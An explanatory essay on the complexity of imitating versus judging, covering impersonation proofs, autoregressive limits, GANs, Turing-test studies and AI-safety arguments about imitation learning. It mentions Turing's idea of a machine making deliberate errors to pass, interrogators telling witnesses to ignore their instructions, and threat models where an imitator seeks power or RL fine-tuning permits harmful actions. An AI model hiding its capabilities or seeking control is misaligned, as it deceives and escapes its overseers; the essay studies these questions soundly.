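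*Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* (Naor, 1996) described the reverse case, in which a machine can learn to score a source's outputs but can't feasibly learn to produce them. Digital signatures illustrate the idea. Only the holder of a private key can compute the signature for a given message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. Suppose a source picks a random 256-bit message and outputs it with its signature and the public key, and each message has only one valid signature. After one example the learner has the public key and can score anything, giving a correctly signed message probability 2⁻²⁵⁶ and an incorrectly signed one probability zero. To produce a new example, it would have to forge a signature. It could repeat the examples it has seen, but the real source would almost never repeat itself.

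So neither skill comes first in general. Tewari (2025) points out in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* that the difference is purely computing time. With unlimited time, a machine could score an output by counting the seeds that lead to it, or turn an evaluator into a generator by working through all the probabilities. If P = NP, approximate counting and sampling would do nearly as well in polynomial time.

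### Alice, Bob and Eve

The signature example also applies to impersonation, which Naor and Rothblum studied in *Learning to Impersonate* (2006). Alice and Bob share a secret that helps Alice recognise Bob. Eve sees every message Bob sends Alice and knows what program Bob runs, but she does not know the secret. She wants to send the next message and have Alice believe it came from Bob.

Suppose the secret is a string of 128 bits. In each round Alice names a random set of positions, and Bob says whether the secret has an odd or even number of ones in those positions. If all the secrets that fit Bob's past replies give the same answer to Alice's next question, Eve can answer it herself. Otherwise exactly half of them give each answer, so Bob's reply halves the number of possible secrets. After about 135 rounds Eve will almost certainly know the whole string.

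This reasoning works for any Bob, although the secrets don't usually divide so neatly. If the plausible secrets lead to nearly the same next message, Eve is ready to impersonate him. If they don't, his next message will tell her something about the secret. Naor and Rothblum turned this into a bound on how long Eve has to watch. Let ε be the difference she can tolerate between her message's probabilities and those Alice expects from Bob, and let δ be her permitted chance of failure. If there are S possible secrets, she needs at most

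> 64 · log₂ S / (δ²ε²)

rounds. With a 128-bit secret and both tolerances at 0.1, that comes to about 82 million, far more than the 135 in the example. The bound has to cover Bobs who give away very little at a time. It doesn't let Eve fix the moment of her attack in advance, because Bob might ignore the secret for the first million rounds and then begin to use it. She has to work out for herself when she is ready.

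The bound also doesn't cover computing time. In the example, each reply is an equation about the secret, and school algebra solves 128 such equations quickly. But suppose Bob deliberately gives the wrong answer one time in eight, at random, and Alice accepts anyone who is right about seven times in eight. About 400 replies would still almost always leave only one secret that fits well. But school algebra works by combining equations, which also combines their errors until the result is no better than a guess. Trying all 2¹²⁸ secrets would work but take far too long. Kearns and colleagues assumed that no fast method exists for noisy equations like these, and used that assumption to show that some simple sources are hard to learn to score.

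If one-way functions exist, Bob can stop Eve from imitating him when she has only polynomial time. He and Alice use their secret as the seed of a pseudorandom generator, and in each round he sends the next n bits of its output. Alice can compute these bits too. To Eve, they look like coin tosses, and if she could predict them, she could distinguish the generator's output from random bits.

### How Eve succeeds if there are no one-way functions

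Now suppose that every function that is easy to compute is also easy to invert on typical outputs. One such function takes all the random bits Alice and Bob used, including those that determined their secret, and returns the messages Eve has seen. It is easy to compute because it only involves running their programs, so Eve can invert it. This gives her random bits that would have led to the same messages, and from those she can read off a secret that Bob might have.

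One complication is that an inverter might always return an unlikely secret that happens to fit. Eve needs one that chooses at random among all the inputs that fit, so that likely secrets turn up often and unlikely ones rarely. Impagliazzo and Michael Luby had already proved that if there are no one-way functions, this stronger kind of inversion is also possible.

The other complication is that Eve's secret may be wrong. Alice knows the real one, so if the plausible secrets still lead to different next messages from Bob, a message based on the wrong one may give Eve away. Eve therefore tests for such differences first. She picks a plausible secret s and imagines a program that tosses a coin. On heads, the program produces the next message using s, and on tails it uses another plausible secret chosen at random. She then uses the inverter as a discriminator, inverting this program on sample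 messages to see whether she can recover the coin toss. If she does noticeably better than chance, s leads to different behaviour from the rest. If that happens for many choices of s, she keeps watching.

When the test shows that nearly all the plausible secrets agree, Eve picks one and runs Bob's program with it. Naor and Rothblum prove that this fools Alice after a number of rounds proportional to log S / (δ²ε⁴). The power of ε is higher than before because the test is imprecise. Eve can therefore impersonate every Bob who runs a fast program if and only if there are no one-way functions.

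### When the imitator doesn't know the program

Eve knew everything about Bob except a short secret, but someone who wants to imitate a letter writer knows much less. In 1990 Impagliazzo and Levin showed how to imitate without knowing the program that produced the examples, using a method called universal extrapolation. According to Naor and Rothblum, the result is that efficient universal learning is possible, on average, exactly when there are no one-way functions.

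An imitator can treat the program that produced the examples as part of the hidden input to a function. The function reads a long string of random bits, interprets the beginning as a program, runs it for a limited time on the rest, and returns what it prints. This function is easy to compute. If it is also easy to invert, the imitator can invert it on the examples it has seen to find a program that could have printed them, then keep running that program to produce more.

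The method automatically favours simple explanations. Random bits produce a particular 20-bit program about once in a million tries and a particular 40-bit program about once in a trillion, so short programs that fit the examples turn up much more often than long ones. Ray Solomonoff had proposed this way of predicting in the 1960s, ignoring computing time. If the true source has a program of L bits, the method loses at most L bits in total compared with someone who knew the program from the start. For a 1,000-bit program and a million outputs, that is at most a thousandth of a bit per output.

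This guarantee assumes perfect inversion, but if one-way functions don't exist, it only follows that typical outputs can be inverted. The examples from one particular 1,000-bit program may make up as little as 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of everything the function can return, so an inverter could fail on all of them and still count as good. So the method is reliable for sources that some fast process is reasonably likely to pick, as a fast program picked Bob's secret, but not for every source someone might define. In 2023 Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima combined the method with Naor and Rothblum's problem. Their version of Eve needs fewer observations and doesn't have to know Bob's program.

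So learning to imitate requires a weaker assumption than P = NP. In Pessiland, the world with hard problems but no one-way functions, a machine might be unable to solve ordinary puzzles and yet learn to imitate the people who set them. Most researchers think we live in a world with one-way functions, where some sources are too hard to imitate. But the proofs use sources built around secret keys, unlike most of what people write, so the theorems don't settle whether ordinary prose is hard to imitate.

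### Learning a listener's taste

Comparisons between appreciating music and composing it usually take the listener's program as given and make the composer search for a piece that satisfies it. In *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate*, Xiao (2010) remarks that Beethoven presumably couldn't solve NP-hard problems, and instead assumes that he and his listeners all run fast programs. The hard part is discovering those programs from examples. Learning to appreciate means hearing pieces that Alice has labelled as pleasing or not, and predicting her verdict on new ones. Learning to create means hearing pieces by Beethoven and producing each possible piece as often as he would.

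Xiao proved that if a fast algorithm could learn to create for every source with a circuit of modest size, another could learn to appreciate for every listener with a circuit of modest size, provided that the pieces also come from a fast program. The proof treats each piece and Alice's label as a single output, so the creating algorithm learns a circuit that produces labelled pieces. There must also be a fast way to invert circuits, because otherwise the creating algorithm would fail on a pseudorandom source. To predict Alice's verdict on a new piece, the machine inverts the learned circuit to find random bits that would produce that piece, then reads the label that comes with it.

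This means that, in general, learning to create is at least as hard as learning to appreciate. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Xiao shows that the order can be reversed for particular kinds of source, with creating easy to learn and appreciating hard. The requirement that the pieces come from a fast program also matters. *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) proves that, for some kinds of judgement about n-bit examples, a learner needs only polynomially many labelled examples when the program producing them is a circuit of size s, but exponentially many when the circuit may be larger by a factor of roughly n · log s.

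### Predicting the next symbol

Most language models are autoregressive, which means that they produce text one symbol at a time (in practice, a word or piece of a word) and compute the probability of each symbol from the ones before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, so the same model can both generate and evaluate text. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) showed in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that this design has a limitation, because some texts are easy to check but have a next symbol that is very hard to predict.

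One example is a source that writes a formula and then an assignment that satisfies it, with every solution of a given formula equally likely. Anyone can check such a text in one pass. If a formula has four solutions and x₁ is true in only one of them, the next symbol after the formula should be "true" with probability 1/4. An exact model has to get this probability right before it writes anything after the formula.

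A model that could do this for every formula could decide SAT. Given a formula φ, the argument goes as follows:

1. Add a new variable t, listed first, and write the formula φ′: "either t is true and φ holds, or t and all the other variables are false."
2. φ′ always has at least one solution, with everything false, so it can appear in a text from this source.
3. It has a solution with t true exactly when φ is satisfiable.
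4. Ask the model for the probability that the symbol after φ′ is "true". It is above zero exactly when φ is satisfiable.

More training wouldn't help, because Lin and colleagues' result holds even with unlimited data and computation during training, and even if the model grows polynomially with the length of the text. The result assumes that no polynomial-size circuits solve SAT, which is slightly stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. Approximating the probabilities doesn't help either, since an estimate within any constant factor would still distinguish zero from something positive. Lin and colleagues also construct a source that, like real models, gives every text some positive probability, and its next-symbol probabilities are still hard to estimate, so the difficulty doesn't come only from demanding exact zeros.

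The problem can also make such a model's probabilities a poor test of its own work, even when a good test is easy to write. If the model gives every text a nonzero probability, it must sometimes rank a formula with a wrong assignment at least as high as one with a correct assignment, even when the two texts have similar lengths and a short program could tell them apart at once.

Like other results about SAT, this one concerns the worst case. It doesn't show how often such formulas come up for a language model, and Lin and colleagues leave open whether most languages that are easy to check cause the same difficulty.

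An energy-based model avoids the problem by scoring complete texts instead of predicting symbols in order. It can score formulas with assignments perfectly, by checking the assignments. But the scores are only relative, and turning them into probabilities means adding up the scores of all possible texts. Producing a text is also difficult, since there is no quick way to work out how to begin. When Lin and colleagues trained energy-based models from scratch, the models predicted text less well than comparable autoregressive ones. A hybrid that multiplied the probability from a trained autoregressive model by a learned correction for the whole text did better, giving a small but consistent improvement on encyclopedia articles, reviews and news.

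In late 2025 Mathieu Blondel and colleagues showed that the two types are mathematically equivalent, with every energy-based model corresponding to exactly one autoregressive model that has the same probabilities. A next-symbol predictor can therefore in principle plan ahead as well as any model that judges whole texts. This is consistent with the points above, because the equivalence doesn't guarantee that the predictor will be small or fast. To score a next symbol, the conversion takes the logarithm of a sum over every way the text could continue, and after F, computing that sum requires counting solutions.

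### Hidden steps

One way to write a satisfiable formula is to choose an assignment, write a formula that it satisfies, and then discard the assignment. An autoregressive model can do the same if it is allowed to write hidden symbols before the visible ones. Lin and colleagues proved that for any language in NP, there is such a model whose possible outputs are exactly the texts in that language. The hidden symbols have to come first because symbols written after the visible text and then deleted cannot affect that text.

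However, the model can no longer score a text easily, because the probability of a visible formula is now a sum over all the hidden assignments that could have led to it. This table shows the different compromises that the main types of model make. It includes diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps, and generative adversarial networks, which train a generator to produce outputs that a discriminator classifies as real.

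| Type of model | Can it produce outputs quickly? | Can it compute their probabilities quickly? |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Yes | Yes |
| Energy-based | Not in general | Only relative scores |
| Autoregressive with hidden steps | Yes | Not in general |
| Diffusion | Yes, though in many steps | Usually not |
| Generative adversarial network | Yes | No |

Hidden steps help less when someone else supplies the formula, because the model can't choose the assignment first and build the formula around it. It can still use hidden symbols as scratch paper, as today's language models do when they reason at length before answering. For F, it could try all eight assignments in a few lines. But a polynomial number of hidden symbols allows only a polynomial amount of computation, so if P ≠ NP, the model will still fail on some formulas.

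The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a simpler example of why the order matters. The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The list's author can pick the primes first, but predicting the line from left to right requires factoring the product. A discriminator that reads the finished line only has to multiply. An imitator with hidden steps could choose its own primes and write lines as good as the originals, but it still couldn't complete a line that someone else had begun.

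Yudkowsky used the example to argue that predicting text can take more intelligence than writing it did, so a model trained on human writing needn't stop at human ability. The mathematical point is correct, but it is little guide to what training will produce. Suppose the product has 270 digits, like the one Weis factored. A model that guesses the first factor's 135 digits at random adds about 450 bits to its loss. It can then find the second factor by division. If one page in a million contained such a line, the average added loss would be less than a thousandth of a bit per page, so training would do very little to push the model towards a factoring method.

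### Fooling a discriminator without learning the source

Imitation becomes much easier if the outputs only have to be new and acceptable. Tewari describes a game, devised by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, in which an opponent picks an infinite set from a known list of sets and reveals its members one by one. After each turn the learner must name something the opponent hasn't shown, and it wins if from some point on all its answers belong to the set. Suppose the possible sets are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, and the opponent has shown 12 and 18. The set could be the multiples of 1, 2, 3 or 6, so the learner can safely say 24, which belongs to all four.

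Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the learner can win for any list of sets, even an infinite one, although identifying the right set is impossible for most interesting lists. Their result allows the learner unlimited computing time and doesn't require its output to be varied. If the set is all the whole numbers, a learner that names only multiples of 6 never makes a mistake, but it misses five sixths of the set.

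Generative adversarial networks are meant to prevent this by training a discriminator alongside the generator. The generator G turns a random seed z into an output G(z). The discriminator D reads an output and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the output came from the source. They compete over the quantity

> E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where E denotes an average, x is an example from the source and the logarithms are natural. D tries to make this as large as possible and G tries to make it as small as possible. If G matches the source exactly, D can do no better than answer 1/2 every time, which gives −2 log 2, or about −1.39. Suppose instead that the source shows four pictures equally often and G produces only two of them. The best discriminator answers 1/3 for those two and 1 for the two that G never produces, which raises the value to about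 −0.95. An ideal discriminator would thus always notice missing variety, and G could improve its result only by producing the other pictures.

Real discriminators are networks of limited size. In 2017 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues showed that a generator can reach nearly the best possible value against all of them by choosing at random from a limited stock of samples. The reasoning is similar to that in the earlier example with 35,000 stored samples. The stock has to grow roughly in proportion to the discriminator's number of adjustable parameters, but its size doesn't depend on how many different outputs the source can produce. A generator could therefore pass with a tiny fraction of the source's variety.

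Such a solution exists, but training may not find it, so Arora and Yi Zhang looked for signs of it in trained networks. They checked batches of generated pictures for repeats, which appear in surprisingly small batches for the same reason that a group of only 23 people will probably include two with the same birthday. If a generator has 100,000 equally likely pictures, a batch of 400 contains a repeat about 55% of the time. A generator with a realistic variety of faces would be very unlikely to produce a near-duplicate in such a small batch, but they found near-duplicates in batches of a few hundred. A discriminator that judged one picture at a time could not detect this, because each picture looked fine by itself.

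Some failures to learn the source are much harder to detect. In 2022 Sitan Chen and colleagues constructed small generators whose outputs are far from the source but that no polynomial-size discriminator in their setting can distinguish from it. These generators contain a pseudorandom generator, so they produce only a small fraction of the outputs that the source could. The result assumes that there are pseudorandom generators in which each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed. If there are, even a perfect result in the training game would not show that the generator had learned the source.

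Whether that matters depends on what the imitation is for. Arora's stored samples are a practical defect because a slightly larger discriminator, or a person who looks at a few hundred pictures, can expose them. If the aim is only to pass, the generators that Chen and colleagues describe don't have this weakness. Only someone who already has the seed, as Alice does with Bob, or who has enough time to search for it could expose them.

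## What would it take for a machine to pass as a person?

The imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, requires a machine only to pass as a person. Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) first describes it as a game for three people. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether interrogators would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He offers this as a clearer replacement for the question "Can machines think?"

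Turing noticed that a machine might think and still fail the test, because it thought very differently from a person. If a man pretended to be a machine, his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once, but nobody would conclude that he couldn't think. Turing called this a very strong objection to the test, but he thought it would stop mattering if some machine did pass.

To pass, a machine has to hide what it does better than people as well as what it does worse. In Turing's sample conversation, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764, and answers 105,621 instead of 105,721. Later in the paper, he suggests that a machine should make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to confuse the interrogator.

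### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that a machine could pass the test without being intelligent. Suppose programmers wrote down every sensible conversation short enough to fit into the test. A machine could search the list for a conversation that began like the one so far, and send the next line. Its answers would be as good as a person's, but the programmers would have done all the thinking behind them.

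The usual reply is that the list would be far too long. If each of the interrogator's messages has ten words, with only four sensible choices for each word, there are about a million possible messages. A list that covers four messages in a row would need about 10²⁴ entries, more than all the world's computers could hold. For 14 messages, it would need about 10⁸⁴ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

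In 2007 the computer scientist Stuart Shieber compared the Turing test to an interactive proof, in which a checker questions a prover it doesn't trust. If the interrogator chooses unpredictably from a huge range of questions, a machine that nearly always answers sensibly can't have stored all the answers in advance and must have a more compact way to produce them. Aaronson made a similar point in a 2011 essay on why philosophers should care about computational complexity.

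This reply rules out a table as the explanation for how today's language models converse. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which researchers have put through the test, has about 405 billion adjustable parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, far too few to hold the table. But the reply doesn't show that Block was wrong about what intelligence is, since a machine with a table would be no more intelligent in a universe large enough to hold it. Nor does it show that every compact program that passes is intelligent. It also depends on interrogators asking unpredictable questions. If most of them ask how the witness's day is going, a short list of stock answers can handle much of the conversation.

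P ≠ NP wouldn't prevent a compact program from passing as a person. Turing pointed out that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine with a finite number of states so well that an interrogator couldn't tell them apart. If such a machine can approximate the brain closely enough, then a program that converses like a person exists, and the difficulty is finding it.

### How often do machines pass?

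Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. This was a forecast, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out, although people often treat it as the pass mark. The paper also describes an online game in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a language model. They guessed correctly 68% of the time overall, and 60% when their partner was a model.

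Games with one witness at a time are hard to interpret, because the interrogator may be too suspicious or too trusting. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, found that interrogators took GPT-4 for a person in 49.7% of games and took real people for people in only 66%. GPT-4's rate is therefore better compared with 66% than with the 50% expected from chance.

In Turing's version, the interrogator compares two witnesses directly. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Interrogators used a split screen to chat with a person and a machine for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. Some of the language models received only brief instructions and background information, while others were also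 given the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The machines also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine over the person in 1,023 five-minute games and in a later study with 15-minute games. The 15-minute results come from Dolan (2026), *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*.

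| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |

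Interrogators could tell people from ELIZA, so they were paying some attention, but they could not reliably tell people from the models with personas. They still could not do so in longer games with three times as many messages. Interrogators in the longer games did somewhat better against LLaMa than Prolific participants did in the shorter ones, but the difference may be due to chance.

However, GPT-4.5 with its persona was distinguishable from a person under the definition used for generators and discriminators. An exact imitation would be chosen as the human half the time, no matter who judged. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time, so a judge who always reversed their verdicts would have been right 73% of the time. The model matched interrogators' expectations of a person better than real people did.

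Interrogators' expectations had little to do with intelligence in Turing's sense. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often based their verdicts on style, such as a typing mistake. Asking about the weather or human experiences worked badly, perhaps because models are trained on so much text about both. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions. Verdicts were also more accurate when they relied on a witness not knowing something that any AI would know. Machines can still be identified by being too capable, as Turing remarked about arithmetic 75 years ago.

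The models needed help to pass as people. Jones and Bergen wrote the persona and chose it after trying five prompts on seven models. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA. Bergen told Dolan that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. Undergraduates were harder to fool, possibly because they could ask about life on their own campus.

Using a language with fewer speakers doesn't seem to help interrogators identify a machine. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested a model in Finnish and predicted that judges would do better than chance, but they gave 17 correct final verdicts and 16 wrong ones, with three undecided. With only 36 games, though, the results are also compatible with judges who are right about 65% of the time. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues,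 2026) covers other kinds of imitation, including captioning images, associating words and estimating colours, in 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges.

### When the judge is a machine

Software can find differences that people miss. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automated judges 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's transcripts and asked them which conversation in each pair was with a person. The original interrogators were right about 55% of the time on these pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time, GPT-5.5 76%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, 89%.

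The persona fooled the language models almost as well as it had fooled people. It reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy from 96% to 59%, GPT-5.5's from 93% to 58%, and human interrogators' from 69% to 40%. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed. It relies on how predictable each word is to a language model, and slang and typing mistakes evidently didn't disguise that pattern. Against ELIZA, which isn't a language model, GPTZero was right only 59% of the time, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were right every time. A judge that combined both approaches might therefore do better than either.

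A small model can also be a good discriminator. Hager and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on labelled transcripts, and it reached 78%, as good as Opus 4.6 without such training. These results don't show that judges can keep up with the latest imitators, because the witnesses dated from 2025 or earlier and the best judges were newer models that may have seen similar text in training. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a study in which seven chatbots caught only three AI participants in 98 tests. Judges that call almost everyone human would get a similar result, but Hager's judges couldn't do that because they had to choose one of two witnesses.

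In principle, a language model has an advantage in recognising its own writing, because it can compute how surprising each word is. A word to which it gave a probability of one in eight carries three bits of surprise. Suppose a model's own text averages 3 bits per word and a person's averages 3.5, with a typical variation of 3 bits from word to word. Over ten words, the total difference is only 5 bits, which is less than the random variation of about 9.5. A judge who sets the threshold halfway between the two expected totals would be right about 60% of the time. Over 400 words, the difference is 200 bits and the variation only 60, so the same method would be right about 95% of the time, if the words varied independently.

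A chatbot asked whether it wrote something doesn't normally consult these probabilities, and its answers are less reliable. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 and other models could pick out their own summaries of news articles better than chance, and that extra training made them much better at it. But in 2025 Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues found that ten newer models rarely beat chance. The models tended to attribute text to the GPT and Claude families, whoever had written it. So a machine may be unable to recognise its own work when asked, even though a simple program that reads its probabilities could identify it.

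### The robot that imitates best by failing

A developer could train a chatbot to fool GPTZero, and then train a new detector on the chatbot's output. Generative adversarial networks learn this way, and the method works as long as the generator can remove the differences that the discriminator finds. In *Against mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered what happens when the generator can't remove them.

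Suppose a person stacks some blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. The useful way to imitate the person would be to stack slowly 95% of the time. But the person never stacks slowly, so by many measures the robot's best imitation is to knock the blocks over every time.

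For example, a robot that always fails does the same thing as the person in 5% of trials. The useful robot does so only when both happen to fail, which is 0.25% of trials. The quantity that a generative adversarial network's generator is trained to minimise also ranks the failing robot as the better imitation, at about −0.20 compared with −0.07 for the useful one. The robots tie when measured by an ideal judge who sees a single attempt, equally likely to come from the robot or the person, because the judge would be right 97.5% of the time against either robot. No measure based only on how well a robot passes for the person would rank the useful robot above the failing one here.

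Christiano argues that a machine can be very capable and still be unable to copy people exactly. Anyone who trains it to imitate people must then decide which differences matter, because a discriminator trained to find any difference doesn't separate the important ones from the rest.

### Meeting halfway

Christiano's suggested solution was for the person to change too. *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes a game with three players. Hugh is a human who can do some task, Arthur is an AI system learning to do it, and Eva is another AI system that sees their work and guesses who did it. (Eva, the judge, is different from Eve, the impersonator in Naor and Rothblum's problem.) Arthur tries to pass for Hugh, and Hugh tries to pass for Arthur while still always completing the task. In the example with the blocks, Hugh could take ten seconds.

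Without Hugh's help, training can stall because Eva's verdicts are all that Arthur learns from. If Eva can identify Arthur by a difference that Arthur can't remove, good work and bad work get the same verdict, and nothing pushes Arthur towards doing the task well. With his help, the game can still get stuck, but only under certain conditions. Christiano assumes that Eva can learn to tell success from failure, and reasons as follows:

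1. Suppose Arthur still fails at the task after long training. Hugh always succeeds, so Eva can tell them apart.
2. Eva's rule divides all the successful ways of doing the task into those it attributes to Hugh and those it attributes to Arthur.
3. Arthur can't learn any of the ways that Eva attributes to Hugh, or it would use one and pass.
4. Hugh can't learn any of the ways that Eva attributes to Arthur, or he would use one to confuse Eva.

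If Eva can't learn a rule that divides them like this, Christiano says the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur can do the task. The intersection can be much weaker than either of them. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, each can cross a room, but their intersection can't move at all.

Christiano intended the scheme for tasks that are much harder to do than to judge, but in some of those Hugh can't adapt his answer to what Arthur can do. Suppose the task is to give the two prime factors of the 270-digit number that Weis factored. Hugh has looked them up, and Eva can check an answer by multiplying. Every correct answer contains the same two primes, so Hugh can't give an easier one. If Arthur can't factor the number, training can't succeed. Essays are different because there are many good ones, and Hugh can look for the kind that Arthur could write.

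### The star that only a person can collect

Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had proposed a similar method, apprenticeship learning, in 2004. Christiano's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* explains it using the same three players. In each round, Eva finds a rule that separates Hugh's behaviour from every strategy Arthur has tried so far. The rule is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as the score in a video game. Arthur then searches for a strategy that gets a high value under the rule. Abbeel and Ng assumed that Arthur could optimise any such rule as well as Hugh, so Arthur could always eventually match him.

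In Christiano's example of what can go wrong without that assumption, Hugh averages 1,000 points in a video game and collects a special star in half his games. Arthur starts at 200 points and can never learn to collect the star.

1. Eva notices the gap in points, and Arthur learns to score 1,000.
2. The only remaining difference is the star, so Eva's new rule is "if it collects a star, it's a human."
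3. Arthur now trains only to collect stars. It never gets one, and because points no longer count, it may stop scoring them.

Arthur has already found a strategy that scores as many points as Hugh's, but searching for a perfect match leads him away from it. Hugh can fix this by looking at Eva's rule and leaving the star alone. He then averages 1,000 points and no stars, which Arthur can match. If the star is worth points, Hugh has to accept a lower score to be easy to copy.

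This only works if Hugh can understand what Eva has noticed. With two features he can read the weights, but a large neural network might detect subtle patterns in his movements that he can neither see nor change. Christiano suggests that AI assistants could help. For example, Hugh could tell an AI-controlled character to "move to point X", so that its movements no longer look human. Researchers may already do something similar informally when they choose tasks and demonstrations that their systems can handle.

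The procedure would also take a lot of human work if Hugh had to play every round. Christiano proposes letting most of Arthur's actions go ahead without review. Occasionally the system would pause before acting, and Hugh, without seeing Arthur's action, would choose one that might pass for it. Eva would then have to say which was which. Arthur wouldn't know when this would happen, so it would have to choose every action as if Eva were about to judge it.

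### Is good prediction enough?

An imitator doesn't need a discriminator if it can learn to predict what a person will do next. *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online discussion, opens by proposing to record how a group of people respond to what a computer shows them, train a program to predict their responses, and run many fast copies of it. It responds to *Against mimicry* by arguing that good prediction already gives us what we want. A predictor would learn whatever human behaviour it can.

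The mathematics partly supports this. Training a predictor minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(person ‖ robot). This measure is infinite if the robot can never stack the blocks in three seconds, and then it can't rank one robot above another. But suppose that one slow attempt in 1,000 happens to finish in three seconds. If the robot fails with probability q, the part of the measure that depends on q is

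> −0.95 · log₂(1 − q) − 0.05 · log₂ q,

which is smallest at q = 0.05. So the predictor's best choice is to attempt a stack 95% of the time, exactly as Christiano wanted.

Swapping the two sides of the measure changes the answer. KL(robot ‖ person) penalises the robot for doing things that the person rarely does. If the person stacks slowly one time in 1,000, and the robot can only stack slowly or fail, its best choice is to fail 98% of the time. Christiano's obstacle therefore depends on how the developer measures success. Prediction avoids it here because it penalises leaving out what people often do more than it penalises adding something of the robot's own. For the same reason, a predictor that can't match people exactly may do things that no person would. *Just Imitate Humans?* accepts that a poor approximation or too few examples could make an imitator fail.

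One commenter argues that a sufficiently accurate imitator has to reproduce even people's habitual errors and chance associations, while a machine with its own goal can ignore most details of human behaviour. A chess program, for example, doesn't need to know how people play badly. The author replies that an imitator only has to predict people in situations it will actually meet, whereas a machine that plans must also predict what would happen if it acted differently.

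Both arguments have some force, but at different levels of accuracy. Language models already learn enough from predicting text to hold a conversation that people can't reliably tell from one with a person. GPTZero's results show that this falls well short of an exact copy. Whether the remaining differences matter depends on whether they affect only the machine's style or also its important decisions.

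### Would an imitation of a person be safe?

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that the remaining differences are unlikely to be catastrophic. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would use such control to let everyone die. A machine that did so would be easy to distinguish from a person, so the better a machine imitates people, the less likely it is to do this.

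Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, several of which depend on how hard imitation is. David Krueger made one of them in 2019, in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. To imitate people's decisions, a machine probably has to learn something like their planning. But planning to achieve a goal as effectively as possible may be simpler to describe than planning with a person's limits and habits. A machine might therefore learn the simpler kind, which could be dangerous. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all of its data, and people don't behave like perfect planners. If a small change to the machine would make its predictions more accurate, training will probably make that change.

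Krueger had responded to an earlier version of this reply in *Just Imitate Humans?*. He suggested that a neural network may learn in bursts, discovering planning first and the human limits on it later, which would leave a dangerous period in between. Cohen and Hutter's reply is convincing about a predictor that has finished learning, but less so about one that is still learning.

Yudkowsky raises two other objections. The first is that accurate prediction is hard enough to require deciding what to think about, so an imitator may contain a part that pursues accuracy as a goal and seeks power to achieve it. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part's choices have only ever affected a calculation inside the computer. The simplest model that fits its experience includes no effects on the outside world, so the part has no reason to try to cause them. The second objection is that a machine able to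 imitate human reasoning must be able to reason towards goals. Cohen and Hutter accept this, but point out that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. A program can calculate what a character would do to take over a company, and use the result only to predict the next sentence of a novel.

The weakest step in the main argument is the assumption that an advanced imitator will imitate well in the situations that matter. Suppose that once in every ten million actions, a machine does something no person would do. A judge who examines 1,000 actions has a 0.01% chance of seeing it, but a machine that takes a billion actions a day would do it about 100 times a day. An imitator can also learn only from situations that people have been in. Nobody has ever had total control over humanity, so the imitator has no examples of what people would do with it.

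The argument doesn't cover most of today's chatbots either, because developers train them further after they learn to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the machine learns to take actions that earn rewards, and developers often limit how far it can move from the original predictor. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, argue that this limit may not control a very capable system. When a predictor is uncertain what a person would do, it has to give some probability to many actions. If it gives a harmful action a probability of one in 1,000, a machine that always takes that action moves only about 10 bits away from the predictor. A limit loose enough to let the machine learn useful new behaviour over a long task could easily allow a shift of that size.

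## Do today's models judge better than they produce?

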